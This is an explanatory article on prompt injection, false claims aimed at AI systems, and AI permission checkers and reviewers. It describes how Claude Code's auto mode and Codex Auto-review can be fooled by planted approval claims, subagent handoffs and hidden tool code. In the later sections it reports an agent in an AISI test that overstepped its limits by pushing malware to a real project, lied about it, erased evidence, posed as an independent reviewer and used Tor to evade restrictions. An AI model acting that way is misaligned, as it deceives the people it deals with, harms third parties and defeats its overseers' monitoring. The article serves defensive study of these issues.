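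According to Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), Judge Walter Spader Jr. discovered the hidden text without software, by noticing odd stretches of white space while working through the case on paper. On 31 July, the judge warned Elliott about concealed text and called a hearing for 4 August. Elliott then hid more text, mostly jokes, in later filings, including a message on the morning of the hearing. Elliott said the original instructions were an audit of the court's AI systems and the later messages were a joke.

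The judge did not believe the audit story. On 6 August, the judge revoked Elliott's right to file electronically, so Elliott must now submit every document to the clerk's office on paper, but left the case open. Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes the judge's reasons at length. The court does not use AI to review filings, so the hidden text did not affect any ruling, but the judge held that the attempt was wrong in itself. Legal procedure requires each side to see what the other tells the court, and a hidden message to the court's or the other side's software breaks that rule.

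The paper requirement also makes technical sense, because a scan of a printed page doesn't contain the original file's hidden characters. Harris Beach Murtha suggests that optical character recognition, which turns pictures of text into characters, picks up white text anyway. Keuper found that the software didn't pick it up when working from an image of the page.

The judge found no earlier US decision on the question and drew on one from Brazil. There, according to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*, the court's AI flagged hidden text in a filing, and the lawyers were fined about $16,000. But Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) mentions tests by lawyers in which only some models pointed out hidden instructions.

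### False reassurance in security logs

Computer systems keep logs of events such as logins and web requests, and security teams increasingly use AI models to sort through them. Many log entries contain text that an attacker wrote. For example, if someone tries to log in with an invented username, the system may record it exactly as typed. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) examines attacks that use such text to address the model. In one example, the planted text is a fake note from the security team's administrator instructing the model to mark the event as harmless.

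Police investigators face a similar problem with seized devices, because the owners could have planted text on them beforehand. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates three attacks on an AI-assisted investigation. Text on the device changed the reported conclusion in one attack, wrote a file to the investigator's computer in another, and caused network traffic in the third. Investigators can't discard a suspect's words, the way a service that screens scripts can discard comments, because those words are evidence.

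These are all demonstrations. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public report of a real intrusion in which false reassurance in a log misled an AI security tool. The lack of reports is weak evidence that it has never happened, because companies rarely publish their logs and a successful attempt would end with a closed alert that nobody had a reason to reopen.

Unlike code comments, logs contain some fields that the system writes, such as the time and the address a connection came from. A security tool can give these fields more weight than any text that came from outside, as long as the attacker has not gained control of the logging system.

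### Why defences against orders leave claims in place

Developers have three main defences against prompt injection. The npm message is a useful test of them because it contains both an order to forget and a claim about testing. Each defence can stop the model from following the order, but the model may still treat the claim as true.

#### Ranking instructions by source

Developers can train a model to give some instructions priority over others. In the version that OpenAI uses, the system message comes first, then the application developer, then the user, and finally the results of tools, such as web pages and files. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the rule in terms of the responses that each source permits:

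Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response satisfies both, otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

B₀ is the set of all possible responses, and Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of source i, with sources numbered from highest to lowest priority. The model takes the sources in order and narrows the set at each step. If an instruction would leave no permitted response, the model ignores it.

Suppose a developer tells a scanner to report malicious packages, and a malicious package contains an order to answer "clean". The model cannot obey both, so it ignores the order in the package. But a claim that somebody tested the package is compatible with either answer, so the rule does not exclude it. The model must still report the package if it is malicious, but the claim may affect the model's judgment of whether it is malicious. Under the same rule, a model could also follow ICML's hidden instruction,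 because adding two phrases to a review need not conflict with anything the reviewer asked for.

Training a model to obey higher-priority instructions works well when the attack is an order. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini against another model that kept revising its attacks. The share of conflicts in which GPT-5-Mini obeyed the higher-priority instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1% on average over 16 tests. It rose from 63.8% to 88.2% against people who adapted their attacks to the model's answers. The trained model did slightly worse on measures of how much users like its answers.

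The model also became more resistant to fake system messages, which is encouraging because a fake system message is a false claim about who is speaking. But the researchers tested only whether the model followed the higher-priority instruction, not whether it accepted false statements of fact.

#### Marking untrusted text

The second defence is to mark the material under review so that the model can distinguish it from the developer's instructions. Breitinger and colleagues report that one such method, spotlighting, reduced the success rate of attacks from over 50% to below 2% in a study by Hines and colleagues (2024), but an attacker who learns a fixed marking scheme can imitate it. Marking also fails if the model ignores the marks, and *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) notes that this may happen when the model has not been trained on the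 particular scheme.

Marking does help somewhat with claims, because it identifies where a statement came from. If the assurance about testing is marked as coming from the package itself, a scanner has good reason to discount it. But the model still has to draw that conclusion, and in the experiments by Shahriar and colleagues, warnings about the source of misleading text helped two models a great deal and made another worse.

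#### Scanning for injected orders

A third approach checks incoming text for instructions before the main model reads it. DataSentinel, a 2025 system that Breitinger and colleagues describe, gives a model its own instruction along with the suspect text. If the model doesn't carry out that instruction, something in the text must have interfered, and DataSentinel flags it. A false statement about testing gives the model nothing else to do, so the model still carries out the instruction and the text isn't flagged.

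Some detectors and trained defences react to the style of an attack rather than its purpose. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that adding a single word fragment common in attacks could raise a defended model's refusals of harmless requests by up to 50%. Such a defence is likely to miss a false claim written like an ordinary code comment and to block honest text that resembles an attack.

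#### Falsehoods compared with orders

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) compared false information with plain orders. Five models prepared industrial documents, such as safety summaries and customs forms, from source material. In 3,000 trials, the researchers planted different kinds of text, either in the source document or at the end of the prompt.

Text that told the model to override its instructions succeeded in 0% of the trials with Claude Sonnet and 30% with GPT-4o. Text that replaced true information with false succeeded in 45% of the trials with Claude Sonnet and 100% with GPT-4o. The three smaller open models did badly against most kinds of text. Watson and colleagues suggest that a false correction looks like a normal request, since users often tell a model that some detail is wrong.

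The comparison is imperfect. The false information came with a request to alter the document, so the test didn't isolate the effect of a false claim. The researchers also measured success by searching the output for known signs of the planted text, so a model that repeated the false information in a warning could have been counted as fooled. And the models were asked to transfer facts from documents, not to judge whether those facts were true, which gave them more reason to trust the source than a security scanner has. Still, it is hard to attribute a gap of 45 to 70 points to these differences alone, and the gap fits the view that models that resist planted orders aren't equally resistant to false claims. False claims can also fail, as they did in Thornton's test.

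*Beyond Belief* (2026) reports that models using simulated tools sometimes acted on false notices even when they said they distrusted them. Warning the models in advance only partly protected them. A system that asks a model whether it believes a claim therefore also needs to check what the model does next.

Watson and colleagues recommend comparing several sources of information to catch false statements before they reach the final document. For the npm package, one such source is its behaviour in a test run, which would show it collecting environment variables and sending them away regardless of any text in its code.

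### When the message itself is evidence

An honest author has little reason to write a message to an AI scanner, because it is of no use to the program or to human readers. Cohen therefore advises treating an attempt to manipulate the scanner as a warning sign in itself. The Connecticut judge reasoned similarly about the white text. According to Berman, the judge said that Elliott could have addressed the AI in visible words, and that hiding the instruction was "evidence of its malicious purpose."

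The strength of this evidence depends on how rare such messages are in honest material. Suppose 1,000 of a million packages are malicious, and 2% of those, or 20 packages, contain a message to AI scanners. If one in 100,000 harmless packages also contains such a message, that adds about 10 packages, and two-thirds of all packages with a message are malicious. But if one in 1,000 harmless packages contains one, that adds about 999, and only about 2% of those with a message are malicious.

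Honest messages to AI models are becoming more common. Many software projects include instruction files for coding agents and AI reviewers. Security researchers keep samples of attacks to test their tools, and research papers reprint them. Teachers hide instructions in assignments to catch students who paste them into a chatbot. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that its defences wrongly interfered with 5.7% of legitimate documents, mostly because technical documentation contains language that resembles instructions.

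Hidden instructions have already led to at least one false accusation. The organisers of NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, hid instructions in papers in 2026 to catch reviewers who used AI. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer found one while reviewing a paper and initially rejected the paper, believing its authors had planted the instruction. Auer withdrew the objection after finding hidden instructions in a second paper and seeing other researchers discuss them online. Other reviewers may have made the same mistake without discovering it. Every paper at ICML contained such text, so all of them would have broken a rule against hidden messages.

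A reviewer therefore needs to know who added a message and whom it helps before treating it as evidence against someone. A conference can compare the file the authors uploaded with the one it sent to reviewers. To find hidden text in PDFs, Lin recommends comparing the characters stored in the file with those that software recognises in an image of the page. This check can reveal hidden false claims as well as hidden instructions.

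It would not have helped with the npm package, where the message was in plain view. A rule against messages to AI would also have failed if the publisher had instead written an ordinary comment about a completed test. Honest programmers often write such comments, so flagging them would produce far too many false alarms, and the scanner would have to judge the package by what its code does.

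## Claude Code's permission checker and an agent's own claims of consent

The AI checker in Claude Code's auto mode also judges by behaviour. It reads the commands the agent wants to run but not the agent's remarks about them. Those remarks are a risk because the agent can plant an approval claim in them. For example, partway through a long task, an agent that wants to delete something may write that the user has already agreed.

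An agent that claims the user's consent may even believe it has it. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might attempt something dangerous. It may be overeager and go further than the user wanted, or it may misjudge what an action affects, for example by mistaking a shared server for its own. Text planted in a file or web page may have redirected it. Or it may be pursuing a goal of its own, though Anthropic said in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice. The checker should block the action whether the agent is sincerely mistaken or scheming, because the user hasn't agreed to it either way.

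### From a command to a verdict

The checker doesn't review many of Claude Code's actions. According to *Permission modes*, a page in Anthropic's product documentation, Claude Code applies the user's rules first. A user can allow a particular command, forbid it, or require approval each time. Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as a blanket permission for Python programs. Claude Code then allows read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder, with a few exceptions for sensitive files. The checker reviews nearly everything else, including most shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes outside the project.

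The check has up to two stages. The first is a fast filter in which a model answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is to block, the model receives the same text with a request to reason carefully, and its second answer is final. The model was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026, and the default is now Claude Sonnet 5.

When the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In March, Claude Code ended the run at that point if no user was present, but according to the current documentation, the agent carries on without the blocked action. An unattended agent can therefore keep trying variations, much as an adaptive attacker would.

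An agent can also hand part of its task to a second agent, which receives the instructions where a user's message would normally be. A checker that watched only the second agent would mistake those instructions for the user's, so all of the second agent's actions would look authorised. Anthropic therefore has the checker review the instructions before the handover, while it can still compare them with what the user wrote. The checker runs again when the second agent reports back, in case something that agent read has redirected it.

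### What the checker does not read

The checker relies mainly on the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the exact commands and other actions the agent requests. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot talk the checker into a bad decision. It also removes tool results, such as the contents of files and web pages, because outsiders can plant text there. The approach resembles metadata redaction in code review, except that the user's messages stay in because the checker needs them to determine what the user wants.

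Anthropic tested two alternatives. When the checker also read the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on a set of real overreaching actions. Anthropic suspects that the longer text was harder to read and gave the agent more opportunity to influence the decision. When the checker read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions of any version, but it blocked things the user had plainly requested. The checker therefore needs the user's words to avoid false alarms, but those words also give it reasons to excuse a dangerous action.

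Withholding the results also deprives the checker of useful information. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels a job with a particular number, the checker cannot determine whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. It also cannot use a command's output to confirm that a code repository is public. Anthropic has filled some of these gaps with evidence that Claude Code collects itself and that the agent has no part in writing. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any such work and gives the checker the result.

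False approval claims could still reach the checker through CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that the checker reads and that usually belongs to the project. According to Anthropic, auto mode ignores checker settings stored in the project folder, because a project could otherwise grant itself permissions. The same reasoning suggests that a team should review changes to CLAUDE.md carefully. An agent might also try to forge the user's messages. By default, the checker blocks it from writing to the session's saved record and from sending keystrokes to Claude Code's own window.

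Anthropic documents these inputs for checks that Claude Code itself requests. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now review the actions instead.

### What 52 actions can show

Anthropic published test results in March 2026. The false alarm rate comes from 10,000 actions in its employees' ordinary work, and the miss rates come from 52 real overreaching actions and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

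| Version of the checker | False alarms, ordinary actions | Misses, overreaching actions | Misses, artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", but it is also the least certain one. It corresponds to about nine misses among 52 actions. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion, is:

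[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 9/52 and n = 52, the interval for the share of overreaching actions the checker misses runs from 9% to 30%. The same formula gives a false alarm rate between about 0.3% and 0.5%, a narrower range because that figure is based on 10,000 actions.

The interval reflects only chance variation, and the true miss rate could be higher than 17% for two other reasons. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this set to tune the fast filter, so the filter may do better on it than on new cases.

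The slower, more careful second stage reviews only actions that the fast first-stage filter has flagged, so it can release actions but cannot catch new ones. The table shows that it raised the miss rate by about ten points. The first stage had stopped roughly three in five of the missed actions before the second stage released them.

### Real approvals that cover too little

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but allowed the action because of "approval-shaped evidence". In the "clean up the PR" case described earlier, it identified the force-push, which overwrites a project's history, but treated the user's request as permission for it. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as permission.

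Removing the agent's prose does not help here, because the user did write the misleading words. The user stated a goal but not how to reach it. Someone who asks a colleague to clear a desk has not agreed to have everything on it shredded. A checker has to determine which action the user approved, on which target, and how many times the agent may take it.

Anthropic tried rewording the checker's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm. People rarely spell out every step they are willing to allow, so a stricter checker also blocks more ordinary actions. If the fast filter, which is stricter, had made the final decision, the checker would have caught about five more of the 52 overreaching actions, but it would have stopped about 850 of the 10,000 ordinary ones instead of 40.

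Under the current documentation, a user can clear a block only by naming both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "you can force-push" is not enough, but the user can clear the block by also naming the branch (the line of work to be overwritten). The approval covers one action unless the user makes it a standing one. Some blocks, including the built-in rule against leaking data, stay in place whatever the user writes.

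If the user writes that the agent must wait for a review before deploying, the checker blocks deployment until the user lifts the condition, even if the agent judges that the condition has been met. But the checker rereads the conversation each time, so a prohibition can be lost if Claude Code drops the message when it condenses a long session. A rule in the settings can't be lost this way.

#### When the request is ambiguous

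In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (April 2026), Ji, Li and colleagues tested how auto mode handles the scope of consent. They wrote 128 software maintenance requests in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted targets or level of risk were not. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's consent. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 93 were edits to project files, which the checker never examines. When the usual tool for a job was unavailable, agents often made such edits instead, with the same effect as a command that the checker would have examined.

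The checker did little better on the 160 actions it examined. It missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked the other 29.7%, but it also blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. A block therefore gave practically no information about whether an action was within the user's permission. Ji and colleagues chose difficult requests on purpose, and they say the result reflects a different workload and doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. The result also predates much of the current documentation. Still, it suggests that the approval-shaped evidence in Anthropic's 52 cases was not a quirk of a small sample.

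*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether defences would block an agent's requests for actions that its task did not need, using 97 office tasks such as updating a rent payment. Claude Code's auto mode allowed 30% of these actions, weighted by potential harm, while four other defences in their standard set-ups allowed between 8% and 13%. Part of this gap arises because Anthropic built auto mode to stop destructive and irreversible actions, not every unnecessary one. Auto mode reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed from 92.4% to 89.0%, a smaller loss than most of the other defences caused.

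To make the agent propose an action, Sharma and colleagues put the instruction in the system prompt, where developers write their instructions. When they put the same instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every action they tried. A checker that relies on the user's permission should be more lenient with instructions in the user's messages, but its protection then depends on keeping other people's words out of those messages. A user who pastes in a stranger's text may give that text the user's own authority.

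#### Agreeing to a command without knowing what it does

A user can request an exact command without agreeing to its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to deploy a project by running a particular tool. The tool deploys the project but also overwrites a source file. Auto mode allowed the command, which was exactly what the user had requested.

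The checker is instructed to consider what a command really does. It can do this for a program the agent has just written, because it sees the tool call that wrote the program, but it doesn't see code that was already in the project. Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks with harm hidden in tools that were already there. Under auto mode, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm. When they replaced the built-in checker with their own system, Caper, and kept the same agent and judge model, 6.9% did. Caper first runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace and shows a model what changed.

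That judge was an OpenAI model, so the 62.7% does not measure the checker that Anthropic's customers use. Wu and colleagues were also testing their own invention, and they did not test it against an adaptive attacker, who could build a malicious tool that behaves well during the trial run and does its damage later. Even so, the checker does not read the hidden code, and a better model given the same input would have no more information about it.

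Their results also raise a doubt about withholding tool output from a checker. Without the trial run, Caper's judge let harm through in 44.1% of the tasks when it read only the command, and in 17.6% when it read the whole conversation, including some tool output. Reading the whole conversation also made it block more of the harmless versions, 61.8% instead of 52.0%. The conversation also included the user's request, so the tool output may account for only part of the improvement. But when the danger is in a file, a checker may gain more from seeing that file than it loses from exposure to planted text.

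### People who approve nearly everything

The alternative to an AI checker is a person who clicks "approve" or "deny". Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and in August that they accepted 97%. Most requests are harmless, so a high acceptance rate is not a problem in itself, but people can develop approval fatigue and stop reading what they approve.

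Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The other two numbers in this table are calculated from the disagreements, which Anthropic also reported.

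| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, the testers stopped only six. Requiring approval from both a tester and the checker would therefore have raised the share of commands stopped by less than one percentage point. The testers also became less effective during a session, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

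Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and it chose the dangerous commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command destroyed one. A developer whose own data is at risk might read more carefully, though the 97% approval rate in normal use suggests that many do not. Anthropic gave no false alarm rates for the study, so it is unclear how many harmless commands the checker or the testers would have stopped.

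The design also left out the main advantage of a human reviewer, which is that the person who wrote a request knows best what they agreed to. The checker's typical error in March was to misjudge this. The testers were carrying out assigned tasks, and the commands were obviously dangerous. The study is therefore strong evidence that auto mode recognises an obviously dangerous command more reliably than a tired person does, but much weaker evidence about cases like "clean up the PR".

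Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model classified 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions as containing serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The difference is consistent with the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and people who approve by hand may do different work.

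The programmer Simon Willison (2026), commenting on the August figures, accepted that constantly asking people for confirmation does not make them safe, but pointed out that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. It may be better to ask people less often and about more important things. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Many of the plan rejections probably concern taste rather than safety, but they show that people read the plans.

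### The prompt injection test

As a second defence against text that tries to redirect the agent, auto mode uses a separate detector that scans tool results before the agent reads them and attaches a warning to anything suspicious. A successful attack has to get past the detector, redirect the agent, and then produce an action that the checker accepts.

Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test this in July 2026. The firm ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Ten runs of one scenario are weaker evidence than single runs of ten different scenarios, because an attack that fails once will often fail again. With the 72 scenarios as the sample, the success rate among similar scenarios could still be as high as about 4%, at 95% confidence.

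The test is also weak evidence about the checker itself. Without permission checks, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average, so the models were already resisting nearly all of them. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not revise them for the models or the checker under test. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that in August the researcher Rehberger succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode in most of a handful of attempts.

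Apollo Research, an AI safety startup, gave the checker a harder test by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the checker after seeing some of these attacks, mainly by giving it more facts about the environment, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo then tested it on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The checker caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This is better evidence of progress than the 0 out of 720 result, because the original checker had failures to correct.

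### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI treats the agent's words differently. Its coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, an isolated area where it can change project files but cannot use the network. It must ask for approval to do anything outside. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode released in April 2026 in which a second Codex agent, rather than the user, answers these requests. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

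OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for this mode, lists what the reviewer sees.

| | Auto mode (Claude Code) | Auto-review (Codex) |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Shown | Shown |
| Agent's visible messages | Withheld | Shown |
| Tool results | Withheld | Shown when relevant |
| Agent's private reasoning | Withheld | Withheld |
| Edits inside the project | Mostly unchecked | Mostly unchecked |
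| Limit on repeated blocks | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

If a Codex agent writes that the user has agreed, the reviewer sees the claim and can compare it with the user's messages. The reviewer can also look up missing facts using read-only actions, although OpenAI notes that it seldom does. It can see, for instance, that a job number came from a search, which Anthropic's checker cannot. Anthropic's test favoured withholding the agent's messages, but it covered only Anthropic's model and test set. Finding out whether withholding them is better would take an experiment that changes only whether the reviewer sees them.

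In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review stopped 90.3% of artificial overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection. The prompt injection figure covers three types of attack and drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, though OpenAI considers most of those additional misses minor. Anthropic's checker caught 83% of overeager actions, but the two rates are not directly comparable because OpenAI's cases were artificial and Anthropic's came from real work. Auto-review also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. Some of the other 0.9% may have been correct refusals, since users approve requests so readily.

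The only direct comparison is by Trajectory Labs, and Anthropic paid for it. Attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, so Auto-review was associated with about two-thirds fewer successes. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the figures. Wu and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison because most of the harm in their tests happens inside the project folder, where Codex would not normally consult Auto-review.

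Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's testers misled Auto-review into approving commands the user had not approved. They also warn that Auto-review is not a safeguard against a model that hides its intentions, since such a model could submit a harmless-looking request or do damage within the sandbox.

When the reviewer refuses an action in Codex, the user can approve it by selecting it from a list of recent refusals. The approval covers one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer can still refuse if OpenAI's policy does not let users override that kind of block. The Codex software, not the agent, adds the record of the approval to what the reviewer reads, so the reviewer doesn't have to rely on the agent's claim of consent or work out from the conversation what the user meant.

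## The AI agent that posed as an independent reviewer in July 2026

An agent faking an approval inside Claude Code or Codex has to pass off its own words as the user's, but on a public website it can invent another person. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did this in July 2026 during a test by AISI, the British government body that evaluates advanced AI models. It submitted malicious code to a real software project, then used a second account to pose as a programmer who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. The project's maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

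### A hacking exercise with the internet on

The test measured how well models can hack. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access, because human attackers have it, and had switched off the model developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block hacking. Ordinary customers don't get the models in this state. Nobody had instructed the agents to deceive people. AISI had not prohibited deception either, because it had not thought this clearly necessary for models with safety training.

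The exercise consisted of 122 runs of seven models, including 43 runs of Mythos 5 and 35 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions (actions outside the limits of the test) in 10 of the runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run, and Mythos 5 took the other 17. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%.

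That percentage is a poor guide to how often the model would misbehave elsewhere. One agent took most of the 19 actions in a single long effort, and the runs influenced one another. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that agents in separate sessions found each other on GitHub and began sharing credentials. Some runs also had faulty instructions that prohibited the intended solution. In 7 of 10 such runs, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route anyway. An agent with an impossible task has more reason to look for an improper solution, though AISI also saw unsanctioned actions in runs with correct instructions.

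### How the agent invented a second reviewer

The agent in the most serious case had faulty instructions, and it first tried permitted methods, which failed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), which summarises Anthropic's account, the agent then found a test machine that contacted GitHub. It planned to put malware into a GitHub project belonging to developers who had nothing to do with the test, expecting the machine to download it. This is a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker reaches a target by tampering with software the target uses.

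The agent opened an account, submitted a pull request containing hidden malware, and emailed the maintainers under invented names. Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report that shows several false assurances. The agent wrote in the pull request that it had done "a quick self-review" and thought the change was ready. It also left a message, made to look like a software bot's output, telling the next AI agent that the pull request was approved and only needed to be merged.

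A member of the public became suspicious, ran some of the agent's code in an isolated environment, and warned everyone that it was malicious. The agent denied this, removed the evidence from the change's history, and said the malware had been included by accident. It then wrote from its second account that it had reviewed the code itself and saw no malware. The first account thanked the second for "the independent verification". According to a summary of the model's reasoning, the agent planned to post the second comment a few minutes after its own denial so the two would not look coordinated.

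### What stopped it

The maintainer's refusal kept the malware out of the project. The public warning was much better evidence than the endorsement, because it came from someone who had run the agent's code and seen what it did. When this tester ran the code, the agent briefly gained access to the test environment, but there was probably little there to damage because the tester had isolated it beforehand.

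AISI learned of the attack separately, after its security team noticed on 28 July that data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. AISI stopped all the related runs within an hour. According to Anthropic, however, this run ended because the agent had used up its token budget, and it was still pressing the maintainers at the time. The alert ended the wider exercise, but the people who had looked at the code were the ones who protected the project.

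Nobody was watching the agents as they worked. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the incident with others at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and says their common failure was a lack of monitoring. At least one warning sign appeared during the run. A smaller model that summarised Mythos 5's reasoning at one point refused to continue because the reasoning described social engineering (manipulating people into giving access or approval) and ways to evade security checks. If AISI had treated such refusals as alarms, it might have caught the agent sooner.

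AISI later reviewed all 122 runs, which contained more than 212,000 messages. It concluded that several cases came close to ending worse and that only human vigilance had prevented this.

### What a second approval is worth

The agent had good reason to make its second account look independent. Suppose the odds are 4 to 1 that a change is safe, and that an honest reviewer approves 90% of safe changes and 30% of malicious ones. One approval then triples the odds to 12 to 1. If a second reviewer examines the code separately and also approves, the odds triple again to 36 to 1, so the two approvals together multiply the original odds by nine. The general rule is:

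odds after both = odds before × [P(A₁ | safe) ÷ P(A₁ | malicious)] × [P(A₂ | safe, A₁) ÷ P(A₂ | malicious, A₁)]

Here A₁ and A₂ are the two approvals, and P(A₂ | safe, A₁) is the probability of the second approval if the change is safe and has already received the first. For two independent reviewers, the first approval does not influence the second, so the last ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3.

If one person controls both accounts, the second approval appears whenever that person wants it to, whether or not the code is safe, so the last ratio is 1. Two approvals from the same honest reviewer therefore triple the odds only once. If the person controlling the accounts wrote a malicious change, the first approval also provides no evidence, and the odds stay at 4 to 1.

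Two separate people are not always independent either. If the second reviewer agrees after reading only the first one's comment, the last ratio is again close to 1, even though both are honest. Two reviewers who rely on the same scanner tend to miss the same flaws.

A maintainer usually doesn't know who controls an account. Suppose the attacker controls every commenting account on half of all malicious changes, and all other comments come from honest, independent reviewers. The table shows how much unanimous approval would then multiply the odds that a change is safe.

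| Approvals, with no objections | All reviewers independent | Attackers control all accounts on half of malicious changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 9 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 27 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 243 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 0.7 |

With two accounts, a safe change gets both approvals with probability 0.9² = 0.81, and a malicious one with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.545. Two approvals are therefore about 1.5 times as likely for a safe change as for a malicious one. Further approvals don't strengthen the evidence that a change is safe, and ten are evidence that it is malicious. Ten honest reviewers would all approve a safe change only about 35% of the time, whereas an attacker's ten accounts would always approve a malicious one.

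The exact figures matter less than the pattern, because real reviewers who dislike a change may say nothing. Praise from many unknown accounts is worth little more than praise from one, as are the claims of majority support that researchers show to AI judges. Approvals are worth more if the maintainer can establish that they come from different people.

### The XZ Utils precedent

People had used what look like invented supporters to pressure a maintainer before. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found in most versions of Linux, and Lasse Collin had long maintained it almost alone as an unpaid hobby. From late 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed useful changes. In spring 2022, other accounts, including ones named Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to share or hand over the work. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer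 and in February 2024 released a version with a backdoor that could have let an attacker run commands on affected servers.

In March 2024, other little-known accounts urged the developers of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, to adopt the latest release. Later that month Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor while investigating why logins to a test machine were taking about half a second longer. The infected versions had mostly reached test and frequently updated editions of Linux, not the stable ones that most servers run.

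Nobody has publicly proved who controlled the accounts. People who have studied the case infer that the accounts were coordinated, because they appeared when useful to Jia Tan, pressed for the same thing, and left hardly any trace elsewhere online. It is unclear how much the pressure mattered, since Jia Tan had also earned trust through real work.

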